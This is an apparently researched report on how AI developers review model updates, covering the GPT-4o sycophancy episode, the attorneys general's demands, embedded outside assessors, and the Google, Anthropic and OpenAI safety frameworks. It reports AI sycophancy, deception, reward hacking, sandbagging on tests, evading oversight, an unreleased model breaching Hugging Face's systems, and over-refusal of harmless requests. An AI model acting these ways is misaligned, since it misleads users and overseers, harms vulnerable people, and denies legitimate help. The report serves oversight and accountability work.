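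A sycophancy score would help with an update like June's. OpenAI wanted GPT-5.5 Instant to adapt when a user disagrees, instead of repeating its original approach. That is an improvement if the user is right, but a model that adapts too readily when the user is wrong is being sycophantic. OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether it checked for this.

### Demands from state attorneys general

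By the end of 2025, public officials were asking the whole industry for the changes OpenAI had promised. In a letter dated 9 December, attorneys general from US states and territories told AI companies to deal with "sycophantic and delusional" outputs. Inside Investigator's *Tong, 41 other AGs turn to AI execs in face of Trump EO* counts 42 attorneys general, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* reports that the letter was made public the next day. It went to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General.

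One demand, that companies run safety tests for sycophantic and delusional outputs before a model's commercial release, closely resembles what OpenAI had promised in May. Others go further. PYMNTS reports that the officials wanted companies to recall a product if they could not stem such dangerous outputs, and to notify users exposed to them. Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025) lists documented recall procedures with proven success, permanent on-screen warnings, named executives responsible for the problem, and independent audits that regulators could review. California Insider's *Tech Companies Should Curb Sycophantic and Delusional AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say* reports that the officials also asked companies to separate decisions about model safety from the pursuit of revenue. That last request recalls the ChatGPT team's interest in how often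 users returned.

In the GPT-4o episode, the proposed duty to test before "commercial release" would have helped only if it covered new versions of a product already on the market. A recall procedure would have added less, since OpenAI restored an earlier version within days without one. The benefit of a recall also depends on the quality of the replacement, and the version OpenAI restored in April 2025 was itself too flattering.

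The letter created no new legal duties, but the officials argued that some chatbot replies might already break existing laws. In many states, for example, it is illegal to encourage someone to commit a crime. The officials asked for meetings and for commitments by 16 January 2026, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. OpenAI replied that it was reviewing the letter and shared the officials' concerns, and pointed to its work to help ChatGPT recognise signs of distress.

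### The outside assessors

Independent assessors inside the company could, in principle, check whether OpenAI keeps promises that the public cannot verify. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced a pilot of such assessments. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which are to evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. Their described role does not include a say in whether OpenAI releases an update to ChatGPT.

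Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests that OpenAI runs on its models after post-training. Staff embedded at OpenAI will examine how well these tests detect behaviours such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers intended. OpenAI's regular ChatGPT updates involve new post-training, so better tests could indirectly improve the review of updates too, if OpenAI runs the same tests on updates as on new models. Transluce does not list sycophancy among its examples, although manipulation is closely related.

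Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes sending six people to OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. They will study training, evaluations and the use of models inside the company. The investigation would not cover an update that made ChatGPT too agreeable unless it also made the model try to undermine those controls.

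Critics have focused on how much access the assessors have. Sam Altman pledged in September that OpenAI would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) think the pilot falls far short of that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it does not meet the pledge, but welcomes the choice of partners and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to do this. For updates, the more basic limitation is the assessors' remit. Even with full access, a team studying subversion or test quality would have no particular reason to ask who approved last month's change to ChatGPT's tone, or whether a tester had objected.

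## Do companies' safety frameworks require a new assessment after an update?

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a safety framework that requires the company to reassess some models after an update. The requirement depends mainly on whether the update makes the model more capable, which the company itself decides. An update like the one to GPT-4o in April 2025, which mostly changed how the model behaved, would require almost no reassessment under the current frameworks.

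The frameworks are voluntary, and the companies revise them often. Anthropic published five versions of its framework between February and July 2026. Small changes in wording can determine whether an update requires a new assessment.

### Google's two conditions

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) centres on Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards. The levels cover help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, large-scale manipulation of people, and the acceleration of AI research. The current version, 3.1, came out on 17 April and adds lower Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but not severe.

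Before Google first releases a new frontier model, it runs a critical capability assessment to test how close the model comes to these Critical Capability Levels. It may skip the assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. The main tests are "early warning evaluations". Google sets an alert threshold for each level, designed to give a warning before a later version can reach the level untested. This safety margin allows Google to release some later versions without a full assessment. If progress becomes too fast for the margin, Google may test more often or move the thresholds.

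Google has to repeat the assessment for a later version only if that version has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and Google believes the increase "could materially undermine the justification" for accepting the model's risks.

Whether an improvement undermines the justification depends on why Google accepted the risks. If a model has reached none of the levels, Google accepts its risks because the model lacks the abilities needed to contribute much to serious harm. Such a model could become far better at translation without weakening that argument. If a model has reached a level, Google relies on safeguards instead, and an improvement matters if those safeguards may no longer be enough.

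Google screens for capability gains with a "material capability change assessment", which it runs on various checkpoints (saved versions of a model) at the end of a post-training run. It considers factors such as the model's origins and size, the kinds of input it handles, and its scores on general benchmarks. To judge whether a gain matters, Google may also run light versions of its early warning evaluations.

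If Google retrained a model and its coding scores jumped, that would probably meet the condition about performance. But if a few automated hacking tests still put the model well below the level for cyberattacks, Google could decide that its original justification holds and release the new version without a full assessment. It could also decide this without the tests, since it only says that it "may" run them.

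Google's screening compares a model with the last version that went through a critical capability assessment, which is not necessarily the last version released. This suits a model that improves in small steps. If five updates each raise a benchmark score by two points, a comparison with the previous release shows a gain of two points each time, while a comparison with the last assessed version shows a gain of ten by the fifth update. OpenAI's comparison of one flattering version of GPT-4o with another in April 2025 shows what can go wrong when the baseline is the previous release. Google's baseline guards against this kind of drift, but only in capabilities.

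The screening also follows new training, so giving a released model a new tool or more thinking time does not trigger it. Google tries to account for such changes when it first assesses a model, by adding suitable tools and computing power to estimate what people could build with it. This works as long as Google foresees the additions.

### How Google's rule changed

Version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) had only the condition about capability. Google committed to another risk assessment whenever a later version of the model had meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, until it retired the model or released a more capable one. It explained that such a change might undermine the justification for accepting the model's risks.

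In version 3.1, Google made this explanation a second condition. The jump in coding scores would have required a further assessment under the old rule, but the new rule requires one only if Google also believes that the jump threatens its earlier conclusion.

The practical difference is probably smaller than the wording suggests, because version 3.0 already allowed Google to leave out steps where a previous assessment was "still appropriate". Version 3.1 is also firmer about screening. Version 3.0 gave the end of a training run only as an example of what might prompt new tests, whereas version 3.1 states that Google does screen models after post-training, and it names the baseline. The new version makes it easier for Google to conclude that an update needs no new assessment, but harder to conclude this without screening the model first.

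Version 3.0 of Google's framework listed "model behavior" among the areas the company tested when deciding whether a risk assessment was necessary. The examples in version 3.1 omit behaviour. A change in behaviour was never enough to require an assessment, but under version 3.0 the people deciding would have had some evidence of it.

### Anthropic's reports

Anthropic assesses risk partly on a schedule. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all models that are publicly available on a chosen coverage date, along with some that only Anthropic's staff use. For each model, Anthropic must describe the safeguards and present evidence about the model's capabilities and behaviour, though it can analyse similar models together.

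An updated model should therefore eventually appear in a Risk Report, however small the update, but this could take almost seven months. If Anthropic chose 1 July as a coverage date and published the report on 31 July, as the policy allows, the report would not have to cover a model updated on 2 July. The next report might not appear until the end of January. Anthropic introduced coverage dates in version 3.4 so that it would not have to include very recent changes at short notice.

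Anthropic must publish a separate analysis between Risk Reports when it publicly releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. The relevant risks concern chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and *misalignment* (a model acting against its developers' intentions) in high-stakes settings. An earlier system card can count as a public analysis.

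Anthropic compares a model with all those it has analysed, including the strongest, so a small model could improve greatly without meeting the condition. For example, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.8 did not go beyond Claude Mythos Preview. A model with that result would not need an off-cycle analysis, although Anthropic did publish a system card for Opus 4.8. The rationale is that a weaker model should add little to the risks Anthropic has already examined, but this is less convincing if the weaker model has looser safeguards or a stronger tendency to misbehave.

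A different rule applies to models that Anthropic uses internally. If Anthropic determines that such a model could pose risks from high-stakes misalignment or automated research "that significantly exceed" those it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Because this condition concerns risk rather than capability, Anthropic might have to publish an analysis if retraining made an internal model much more inclined to deceive its overseers, even if the model gained no new abilities. This is the closest any of the three companies comes to a trigger based on propensity, but it would not cover a chatbot that flatters people.

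Anthropic's policy also covers changes to safeguards, such as the filters that block dangerous answers. The company must either keep to the practices it described in its last Risk Report or track and report notable changes, usually in the next report. It should make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. If Anthropic loosened a filter, it would normally explain the change some months later, and the policy does not explicitly require it to publish a new assessment first.

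Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives an idea of how much attention an ordinary update might get. Its chapter on misalignment runs to more than 60 pages, and about one of them covers models other than Claude Mythos 5 and a model called Model 2. Concentrating on the most capable models makes sense in a report on catastrophic risk, but people who want to know how retraining has changed a smaller model will probably have to look elsewhere.

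### Anthropic's earlier numerical triggers

Anthropic used to have more precise triggers. From October 2024, its policy called for a comprehensive assessment after either a fourfold increase in "effective compute" or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, replacing version 2.2 from May 2025.

Effective compute is the amount of computing used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods, so doubling both increases it fourfold. Since post-training uses far less computing than pre-training, the six-month limit probably mattered more for updates. Under a rule like Anthropic's, OpenAI would have had to reassess GPT-4o at least once in its first year, even if each of the five updates was modest.

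Anthropic doubled the original three-month limit because the short deadline had led its teams to put frequent testing ahead of more thorough testing and better methods. In its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) also acknowledges that it finished one round of evaluations three days late under the old limit, and argues that the extra time improved their quality.

That admission shows an advantage of numerical triggers. Anthropic could measure its breach in days, and an outsider who knew the dates could have done the same. Nobody can check "significantly more capable" this way, because Anthropic gives no figure for it.

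The move towards judgement began before the rewrite. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for each future frontier model "clearly exceeding" Opus 4.5's capabilities, and it published one for Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026. It said it was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research, and that the necessary assessments were more subjective than it would like. A precise trigger for testing is less useful if the tests no longer give clear answers.

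Anthropic's policy still sets a time limit, and the company must now report on its models at least every six months. It no longer sets a fixed amount of progress that would require the company to act sooner.

### OpenAI's covered deployments

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from 15 April, nine days before the company began releasing the GPT-4o update that it later withdrew. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself, and sets two thresholds in each area. A model with "High" capability could significantly increase existing dangers, and one with "Critical" capability could create new kinds of danger.

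OpenAI's framework applies to "any new or updated deployment" with "a plausible chance" of reaching a threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. In these reports, OpenAI explains how a model could lead to severe harm and how well its safeguards would prevent that harm.

A weak model can improve without a new assessment as long as it has no plausible chance of reaching High. Once a model has reached High and has a Safeguards Report, it can also improve further if the same safeguards still deal with the risks. An update is most likely to require a new assessment when it might move a model up a level.

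OpenAI gives four examples of covered deployments. Two are new frontier models and AI agents that substantially extend what AI can do. The others concern models that already exist:

- A significant change in "deployment conditions" counts if it makes OpenAI's existing reports "no longer reasonably applicable". OpenAI mentions letting customers fine-tune a model, releasing its weights, and adding significant new features.
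- Incremental updates count if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". The same goes for distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones.

The rule on deployment conditions can apply even when the weights stay the same, so it covers changes that Google's screening would miss. If customers can fine-tune a model, for example, some may train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. An assessment that relied on those refusals would no longer be valid. A new feature that lets a model operate laboratory software could also invalidate an assessment, by making the model's knowledge of biology more useful.

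The rule on incremental updates is harder to apply because OpenAI can hardly know that an update has caused an unexpectedly large increase in capability without testing the model. The rule does not specify which tests every update must go through. OpenAI's regular offline evaluations would probably reveal a large improvement in mathematics or coding, but they might miss one limited to, say, planning laboratory work.

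OpenAI says in a footnote that models it fine-tunes from one below the High threshold "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. Most updates to a chatbot are further training of an existing model, so this footnote would apply to many updates to a model below High.

Before releasing a covered model, OpenAI has to run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews the report and can request deeper work, such as testing by outside experts. It also decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear. The company's leadership has the final say on the group's recommendations about safeguards. OpenAI adopted automated tests partly because it was releasing models more often. Repeating them for an update should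 take relatively few resources, but the framework requires them only for covered models.

These rules may soon change. OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approached or reached the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). An unreleased OpenAI model had also breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was still using the existing framework when it classed Astra as its first model with Critical cybersecurity capability in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September. In 2025, it had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. A separate document on legal requirements, published in May by OpenAI (2026), left the framework as "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

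### The current rules compared

| Rule | Trigger | Baseline | Who decides | Does a change in propensity alone count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, version 3.1 | A material gain in capability that could undermine the case for accepting the risks | Last version to receive a critical capability assessment | Google | No |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, public models | Release of a "significantly more capable" model | All models whose relevant risks Anthropic has analysed in public | Anthropic | No |
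| Anthropic, version 3.4, internal models | Significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research | All models whose relevant risks Anthropic has analysed in public | Anthropic | Possibly, if it creates such a risk |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, Risk Reports | Three to six months since the last report | None needed | Set by the calendar | No change is needed |
| OpenAI, version 2 | A plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks existing safeguards do not address | Existing Capabilities and Safeguards Reports | OpenAI, with its Safety Advisory Group settling unclear cases | Not normally, but arguably if the safeguards depend on it |

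The rules also require different things once they apply. Google and OpenAI have to test an updated model before releasing it. Anthropic's rules for updates mainly require it to publish an analysis, which it can do after release.

Each company judges its own updates. Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, Google reviews its own compliance at least as often, and OpenAI lets employees report possible violations. These checks might reveal that a company had ignored a trigger for a new assessment. But none of the rules requires a company to announce that it examined an update and decided none was needed, so when it releases an updated model without new safety results, outsiders cannot tell whether it screened the model.

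### Applying the rules to an update like GPT-4o's

Suppose each company retrains a popular chatbot on its users' ratings. The new version scores about the same in science, mathematics and coding, and is no better at helping with weapons or cyberattacks. But it now praises weak business plans and congratulates people who stop taking their medication.

Google would screen the new version after post-training, find no material increase in performance, and have no duty to go further. Its framework includes a level for harmful manipulation, which a model reaches only if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. Google treats this as a risk of misuse, in which someone uses a model to manipulate others. The flattering chatbot does not fit this level, because it mostly confirms what its users already think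 and nobody is using it to manipulate them. Even if it did fit, Google would carry out the full assessment only after finding a gain in capability.

Anthropic would not have to publish an off-cycle analysis, since the new version is no more capable than the old one. Its next Risk Report would cover the model if the model was still available on the coverage date. The faulty GPT-4o update lasted about five days. Even if coverage dates came every three months, a given five-day period would have only about a one in 18 chance of including one. A Risk Report that did cover the model would focus on catastrophic risks and might not mention the flattery.

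The new version would not fall under OpenAI's framework. It is neither a frontier model nor an agent, and people use it under the same conditions as before. Its capabilities have not increased unexpectedly, and it is no more likely to reach a threshold.

The real GPT-4o update was slightly less clear-cut, because OpenAI said the update had also improved the model's problem-solving in science and mathematics. But in the framework it had published nine days earlier, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A modest improvement to GPT-4o was unlikely to change that, so OpenAI's decision not to run frontier-risk checks on the update was consistent with its own rules.

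The answer could be different for a more dangerous model. Suppose a chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon, and its developer relies partly on training it to refuse such requests. An update that makes the chatbot more agreeable might also make it more likely to comply when a user claims to be a vaccine researcher. The model's capabilities would be the same, but one of the safeguards would be weaker.

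OpenAI's framework could well cover this update, because the existing Safeguards Report would no longer address the risk. OpenAI also promises to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected. Under Google's framework, the agreeable model would still not meet the conditions for a new capability assessment. However, once a model has reached a capability level, Google releases it only after an internal body has accepted the remaining risk, and it may revise that judgement in light of incidents and monitoring. The framework does not make clear whether every later version of the model needs a new decision. Anthropic would have to report a notable change in its safeguards, generally in its next Risk Report.

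Propensities therefore matter in these frameworks, but mainly once a model is capable enough to be dangerous. Google's lower level for stealth and situational awareness is another example. Once a model reasons well enough that it might significantly undermine human control, Google carries out periodic assessments that may consider the model's propensities. All of these reviews concern severe or significant risks, and a company still has to notice that an update has changed the relevant behaviour.

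### Why the frameworks leave out ordinary behaviour

The companies wrote their frameworks for rare and extreme harms. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It set this high threshold so that the worst risks receive attention in proportion to their size, and says that its other safety work addresses many lesser harms. Anthropic covers lesser harms through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society, because it wants its Responsible Scaling Policy to stay focused on catastrophic risks. Google also presents its framework as a complement to its other safety practices.

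A practical argument for this division is that serious tests of whether a model could help make a weapon take time and experts, and repeating them whenever a chatbot's tone changes would nearly always produce the same result. Anthropic's experience with its three-month limit suggests that requiring assessments too often can make each one worse.

The division also makes the other reviews important. In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks and said it would handle it in other ways, including through its Model Spec, restrictions on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. Less than two weeks later, it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Tracking persuasion would probably not have helped, since the update's main fault was agreeing with people rather than changing their minds. But OpenAI had approved the update through the kind of review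 that the frameworks rely on for such risks.

The companies' frameworks mention these other reviews but don't specify when an updated model must repeat them. The closest thing to such a rule is OpenAI's May 2025 promise to explicitly approve a model's behaviour at each launch. OpenAI made that promise in a blog post, and more than a year later it was still using the version of its framework from before the GPT-4o update.

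## How did Google assess the successive Gemini previews?

Google publicly released three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro between 25 March and 5 June 2025, before making the model generally available later in June. It ran its full frontier tests on the first version and mostly relied on those results when it released the second. It published a model card for the first version three weeks after releasing it, and published the full technical report only after releasing the third.

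The table shows this record alongside those of later Gemini models. "Frontier tests" here means the tests Google runs under its safety framework to see how close a model comes to a Critical Capability Level.

| Model | Public from | Safety documents | Frontier tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Pro Experimental | 25 March 2025 | Six-page card on 16 April, much longer card by 9 May | Full tests, with results published after release |
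| 2.5 Pro Preview | 6 May 2025 | Revised card on 9 May | Some new cybersecurity tests, other results carried over from March |
| 2.5 Pro, third preview and final version | June 2025 | Technical report on the 2.5 family in late June | Reported for the family |
| 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | Its own card, dated 1 August | Full tests |
| 3 Pro | November 2025 | Card and separate frontier report | Full tests |
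| 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Its own card | Full tests |
| 4 Argon | October 2026 | Card and a report of more than 90 pages | Full tests |

### Access before documentation

Google released the first version as an "experimental" model and announced that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but published no model card. Two weeks later, Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, compared this with Google's earlier promises. At the White House in July 2023, Google and other developers had pledged to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. The reports were to include tests for dangerous capabilities and the results of adversarial testing. Google made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

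A Google DeepMind spokesperson had told the reporters on 2 April that the company ran development and assurance evaluations before the release, and that documentation was "forthcoming". Development evaluations monitor a model during and after training, while staff outside the team that built the model run assurance evaluations. Google treats frontier tests as separate from both, and the spokesperson did not mention them, so the reply does not show whether Google had finished them by 25 March.

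One possible reason Google did not wait is that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a Critical Capability Level, as it wrote in the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). If its alert thresholds left enough margin, Google could have launched a new generation based on the previous one's results.

The first model card, from 16 April, was six pages long. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager". It lacked, for example, the results of attempts to trick the model into giving instructions for bioweapons. Bankston thought that Google either hadn't finished its testing or had decided to hold back the results until all its users had access to the model. A Google spokesperson called any suggestion that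 the company had broken its commitments "inaccurate" and said that a fuller report would come with the final version.

That answer depended on the labels "experimental" and "preview", which suggest a limited trial. But people could already use the model through Google AI Studio, with some restrictions, and Google was making it widely available to American college students. Google planned a detailed technical report only "once per model family", after the 2.5 series became generally available, so it could replace the model several times before the report came out.

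A long report on a version that Google replaces six weeks later would soon be out of date, which is a reason to wait. But calling a model a preview doesn't change what people can do with it, including misuse it. Bankston also worried that the "once per model family" schedule might mean no separate results for versions fine-tuned for purposes such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original model.

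### One card for two models

By 9 May 2025 the card had grown to 17 pages, more than half of them about frontier safety, and it covered two models. Google explained in a footnote that the model it had previously called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" was now "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)". The name on the cover had referred to that model just over three weeks earlier, but it now referred to the version of 6 May, "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview (05-06)".

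According to the footnote, Google had updated the names throughout, but much of the frontier section kept the old one. That section describes how "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" performed on tests that Google had run only on the March version. Readers who missed the update notes at the end of each part could easily mistake these for results on the newer model. The summary table is clearer because it has a column for each version, and the May column contains only "N/A" in three of the four risk areas.

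Those areas were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; machine learning research; and deceptive alignment, which here means the ability to evade human oversight. Google argued that the May version was unlikely to reach a Critical Capability Level because the March version had not reached an alert threshold in any of these areas.

Google could not argue this for cybersecurity. The March version had passed the alert threshold for the level at which a model makes high-impact cyberattacks at least ten times cheaper, and Google thought that a revision within the next few months might reach that level. It therefore repeated some of the cybersecurity tests. On the main set of challenges, the March version had solved 21 of 48 and the May version solved 22, including the same number of hard ones. Google concluded that the two versions were about equally capable and that the new one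 was below the level.

This was a sensible division of work, because Google retested the one area where it no longer had a safety margin. The general benchmarks also support the assumption that little else had changed. The May version was better at generating code, scoring 75.6% on one benchmark, up from 70.4% in March, but it was slightly worse on many other benchmarks. Since it had become slightly worse at science and mathematics, it was unlikely to have become much better at helping with a biological weapon.

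Results on the ordinary safety tests changed between the two versions. Google ran the same automated tests on both and reported, in percentage points, how each differed from an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Automated test | March version | May version | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking safety rules in text | −7.0 | −8.6 | Lower |
| Breaking safety rules across languages | −2.14 | −1.87 | Lower |
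| Breaking safety rules in answers about images | −0.8 | −2.8 | Lower |
| Tone when refusing | +5.7 | +7.9 | Higher |
| Following instructions while remaining safe | +4.3 | +10.9 | Higher |

The May version did better than the March version on four of the five scores. Google used the same baseline, Gemini 1.5 Pro, for both, so readers can work out the change between them, which they could not do for most of OpenAI's updates that year. But the scores are differences from that baseline, so readers cannot tell how often either version broke the rules. If Gemini 1.5 Pro broke them on 20% of the text prompts, for example, the March version did so on 13% and the May version on 11.4%. If Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate was 9%, the May version's was 0.4%.

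Staff outside the model team did less testing of the May update than of the March version. Google reported that the March version had low violation rates in their tests of its safety policies generally, but for the May version it mentioned only child safety.

Google also corrected earlier published results in the revision. It recalculated the March version's score on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, using the method of METR, the organisation that developed the benchmark. The average in the corrected table is 0.73, where 1 represents a good human solution, but the text still gives the model's average as roughly 10–30% of human expert performance. Google did not explain how the two figures relate, though they may measure different things.

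### The June version and the full report

Google released the third version on 5 June and planned to end support for the May version two weeks later. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the new version was better at coding, reasoning, science and mathematics, and had gained 24 points on a leaderboard where people vote for the answer they prefer. He also said Google had changed the style and structure of the model's answers in response to feedback.

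Some users soon complained that the new version flattered them, and a few compared it with the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had withdrawn five weeks earlier. Others liked it, and the complaints don't show how often the flattery happened. Somewhat firmer evidence about 2.5 Pro in general comes from a later post about Gemini 3, in which thezvi noted that 2.5 Pro had reached the top of the sycophancy scale on SpiralBench. This benchmark uses a language model to judge whether chatbots flatter people or reinforce their delusions. None of the five automated tests in the May card measured sycophancy, and the tone test covers only how a model refuses.

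The technical report, about 70 pages long, followed in late June (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*), three months after the model first reached the public. Google concluded that the 2.5 models had kept "robust" safety metrics while becoming much more helpful. It was still preparing in case a later version reached the cybersecurity level.

### The lawmakers' letter

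In late August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust". They objected to the late model card, its lack of detail about outside evaluations, and Google's refusal to confirm whether government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model. They wanted Google to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model, publish safety evaluations on a set timetable for every release, and name the outside testers and say when they tested the model.

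A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Nolan that the company was keeping its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. The spokesperson said Google's models, including Gemini 2.5, undergo "rigorous safety checks", some of them by the UK institute and other outside testers.

Google had now confirmed the institute's involvement, which answered one of the complaints but not the main one, about timing. A company can test a model rigorously and still publish the results too late for anyone to use them. The pledges, as Nolan and Kahn quoted them, set no deadline, so Google could argue that a card after three weeks and a report after three months were enough. But the White House pledge applied to "major public model releases", which seems clearly to include a model that Google promoted as leading the field and gave to students.

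### Deep Think

By the time of the letter, Google had already treated another version of the model differently, running the full frontier tests on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. This version considers several hypotheses in parallel before it answers, and Google gave it extra reinforcement learning on multi-step reasoning and mathematical proofs. According to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), dated 1 August, Google ran the full tests because of "exceptional differences" between Deep Think and the 2.5 Pro models it had already evaluated. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Deep Think scored 34.8%, compared with 21.6% for 2.5 Pro.

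In the spring, 2.5 Pro had been below Google's alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but Deep Think reached it in testing. Google said it needed further study to decide whether Deep Think had also reached the capability level that the alert warns of. It released the model anyway, with extra safeguards such as monitoring for misuse and closing abusive accounts.

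This is the best evidence in the Gemini record for testing again. Google's safety margin should have ensured that no model reached a level before the next regular round of tests, but about four months after the first release of 2.5 Pro, the company could no longer be sure that none had. It found the problem through its rule about exceptional jumps in capability. Google would have missed the change if it had treated Deep Think as another setting of 2.5 Pro and carried over the old results. OpenAI had done this with o3-pro that June, when it referred readers of the announcement to the o3 card, though the cases differ somewhat because Deep Think had new training as well as more time to think.

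Deep Think's rate of breaking safety rules in text was 16.3 percentage points lower than 2.5 Pro's, but it did 9.9 points worse at following instructions because it sometimes refused harmless requests.

### Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro

Google published a model card and safety results for Gemini 3 Pro when it released the model in November 2025. Thezvi considered this an improvement on the Gemini 2.5 release. In the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google promised more essential information than in its earlier cards. A separate frontier report described how Google used published research, case studies and expert surveys to choose scenarios in which the model might contribute to severe harm. Google acknowledged that its estimates of the harm were highly uncertain.

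Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, is a better test of how Google treats updates because it is a revision of 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) refers readers to the 3 Pro card for the architecture, training data, known limitations and safeguards. But Google ran a full frontier evaluation of the new model, concentrating on its Deep Think mode.

Google said it tested 3.1 Pro under its framework, which calls for testing models at fixed intervals and whenever Google detects a significant jump in capability. The company did not specify which reason applied, but a jump seems plausible. On ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, 3.1 Pro scored 77.1%, compared with 31.1% for 3 Pro.

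Some frontier results also changed noticeably. The model averaged 1.27 on RE-Bench, up from 1.04, and succeeded almost every time on three situational awareness tests that no earlier model had solved consistently. It remained below the alert thresholds in both areas, partly because its results on the other situational awareness tests were erratic. In cybersecurity, where 3 Pro had already passed the alert threshold, Google did extra testing and found greater capability, but not enough to reach the critical capability level. Deep Think mode did considerably worse than the ordinary mode on those tests once Google accounted for computing costs. Google could hardly have predicted this from the benchmarks, on which extra thinking usually helps.

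Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for weapons in August 2025, but six months later 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode, a stronger model on general benchmarks, was below it. Google had published a new version of its framework in between, and the wording of the level had changed from help for "low-resourced" attackers in the August card to help for "low to medium resourced" attackers in the February one. The threshold or the tests may therefore have changed. Google did not discuss the difference in the 3.1 card, so outsiders can't tell whether the newer model is less dangerous or was judged by a different standard.

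The ordinary safety scores have a milder version of the same problem. On the automated tests, 3.1 Pro scored within about a third of a percentage point of 3 Pro, and Google's staff read the flagged answers and found that the apparent losses were overwhelmingly false positives or minor. But the baseline changed from Gemini 1.5 Pro in the May 2025 card to 2.5 Pro for Deep Think and then to 3 Pro. In each of these cards, Google warned that it had improved its tests, so the results were not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. Readers can therefore compare each model with its baseline, but they cannot combine those comparisons to see how far the models have drifted since 2025.

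Google also gave less detail. It referred readers of the 3.1 card to the 3 Pro report for more on the evaluations and safeguards. In July 2026, 3 Pro was still the only model with a full safety report on Google DeepMind's safety page.

### The Gemini 4 models of autumn 2026

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, Carbon and Neon between 30 September and 18 November 2026. Argon came first, and *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) described it as "rolling out soon". A post on its safety, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), followed on 13 October, which is also the date Google gives for the latest update of Argon's model card.

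Google gave Argon a new assessment, much broader than that of any 2.5 model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, with separate sections on outside testing for the first three. It also covers how well the safeguards resist attempts to get round them. A chapter on alignment examines cheating and overreach, which are propensities rather than capabilities. For the weapons tests, Google also considered whether the model might have noticed that it was being tested or underperformed on purpose.

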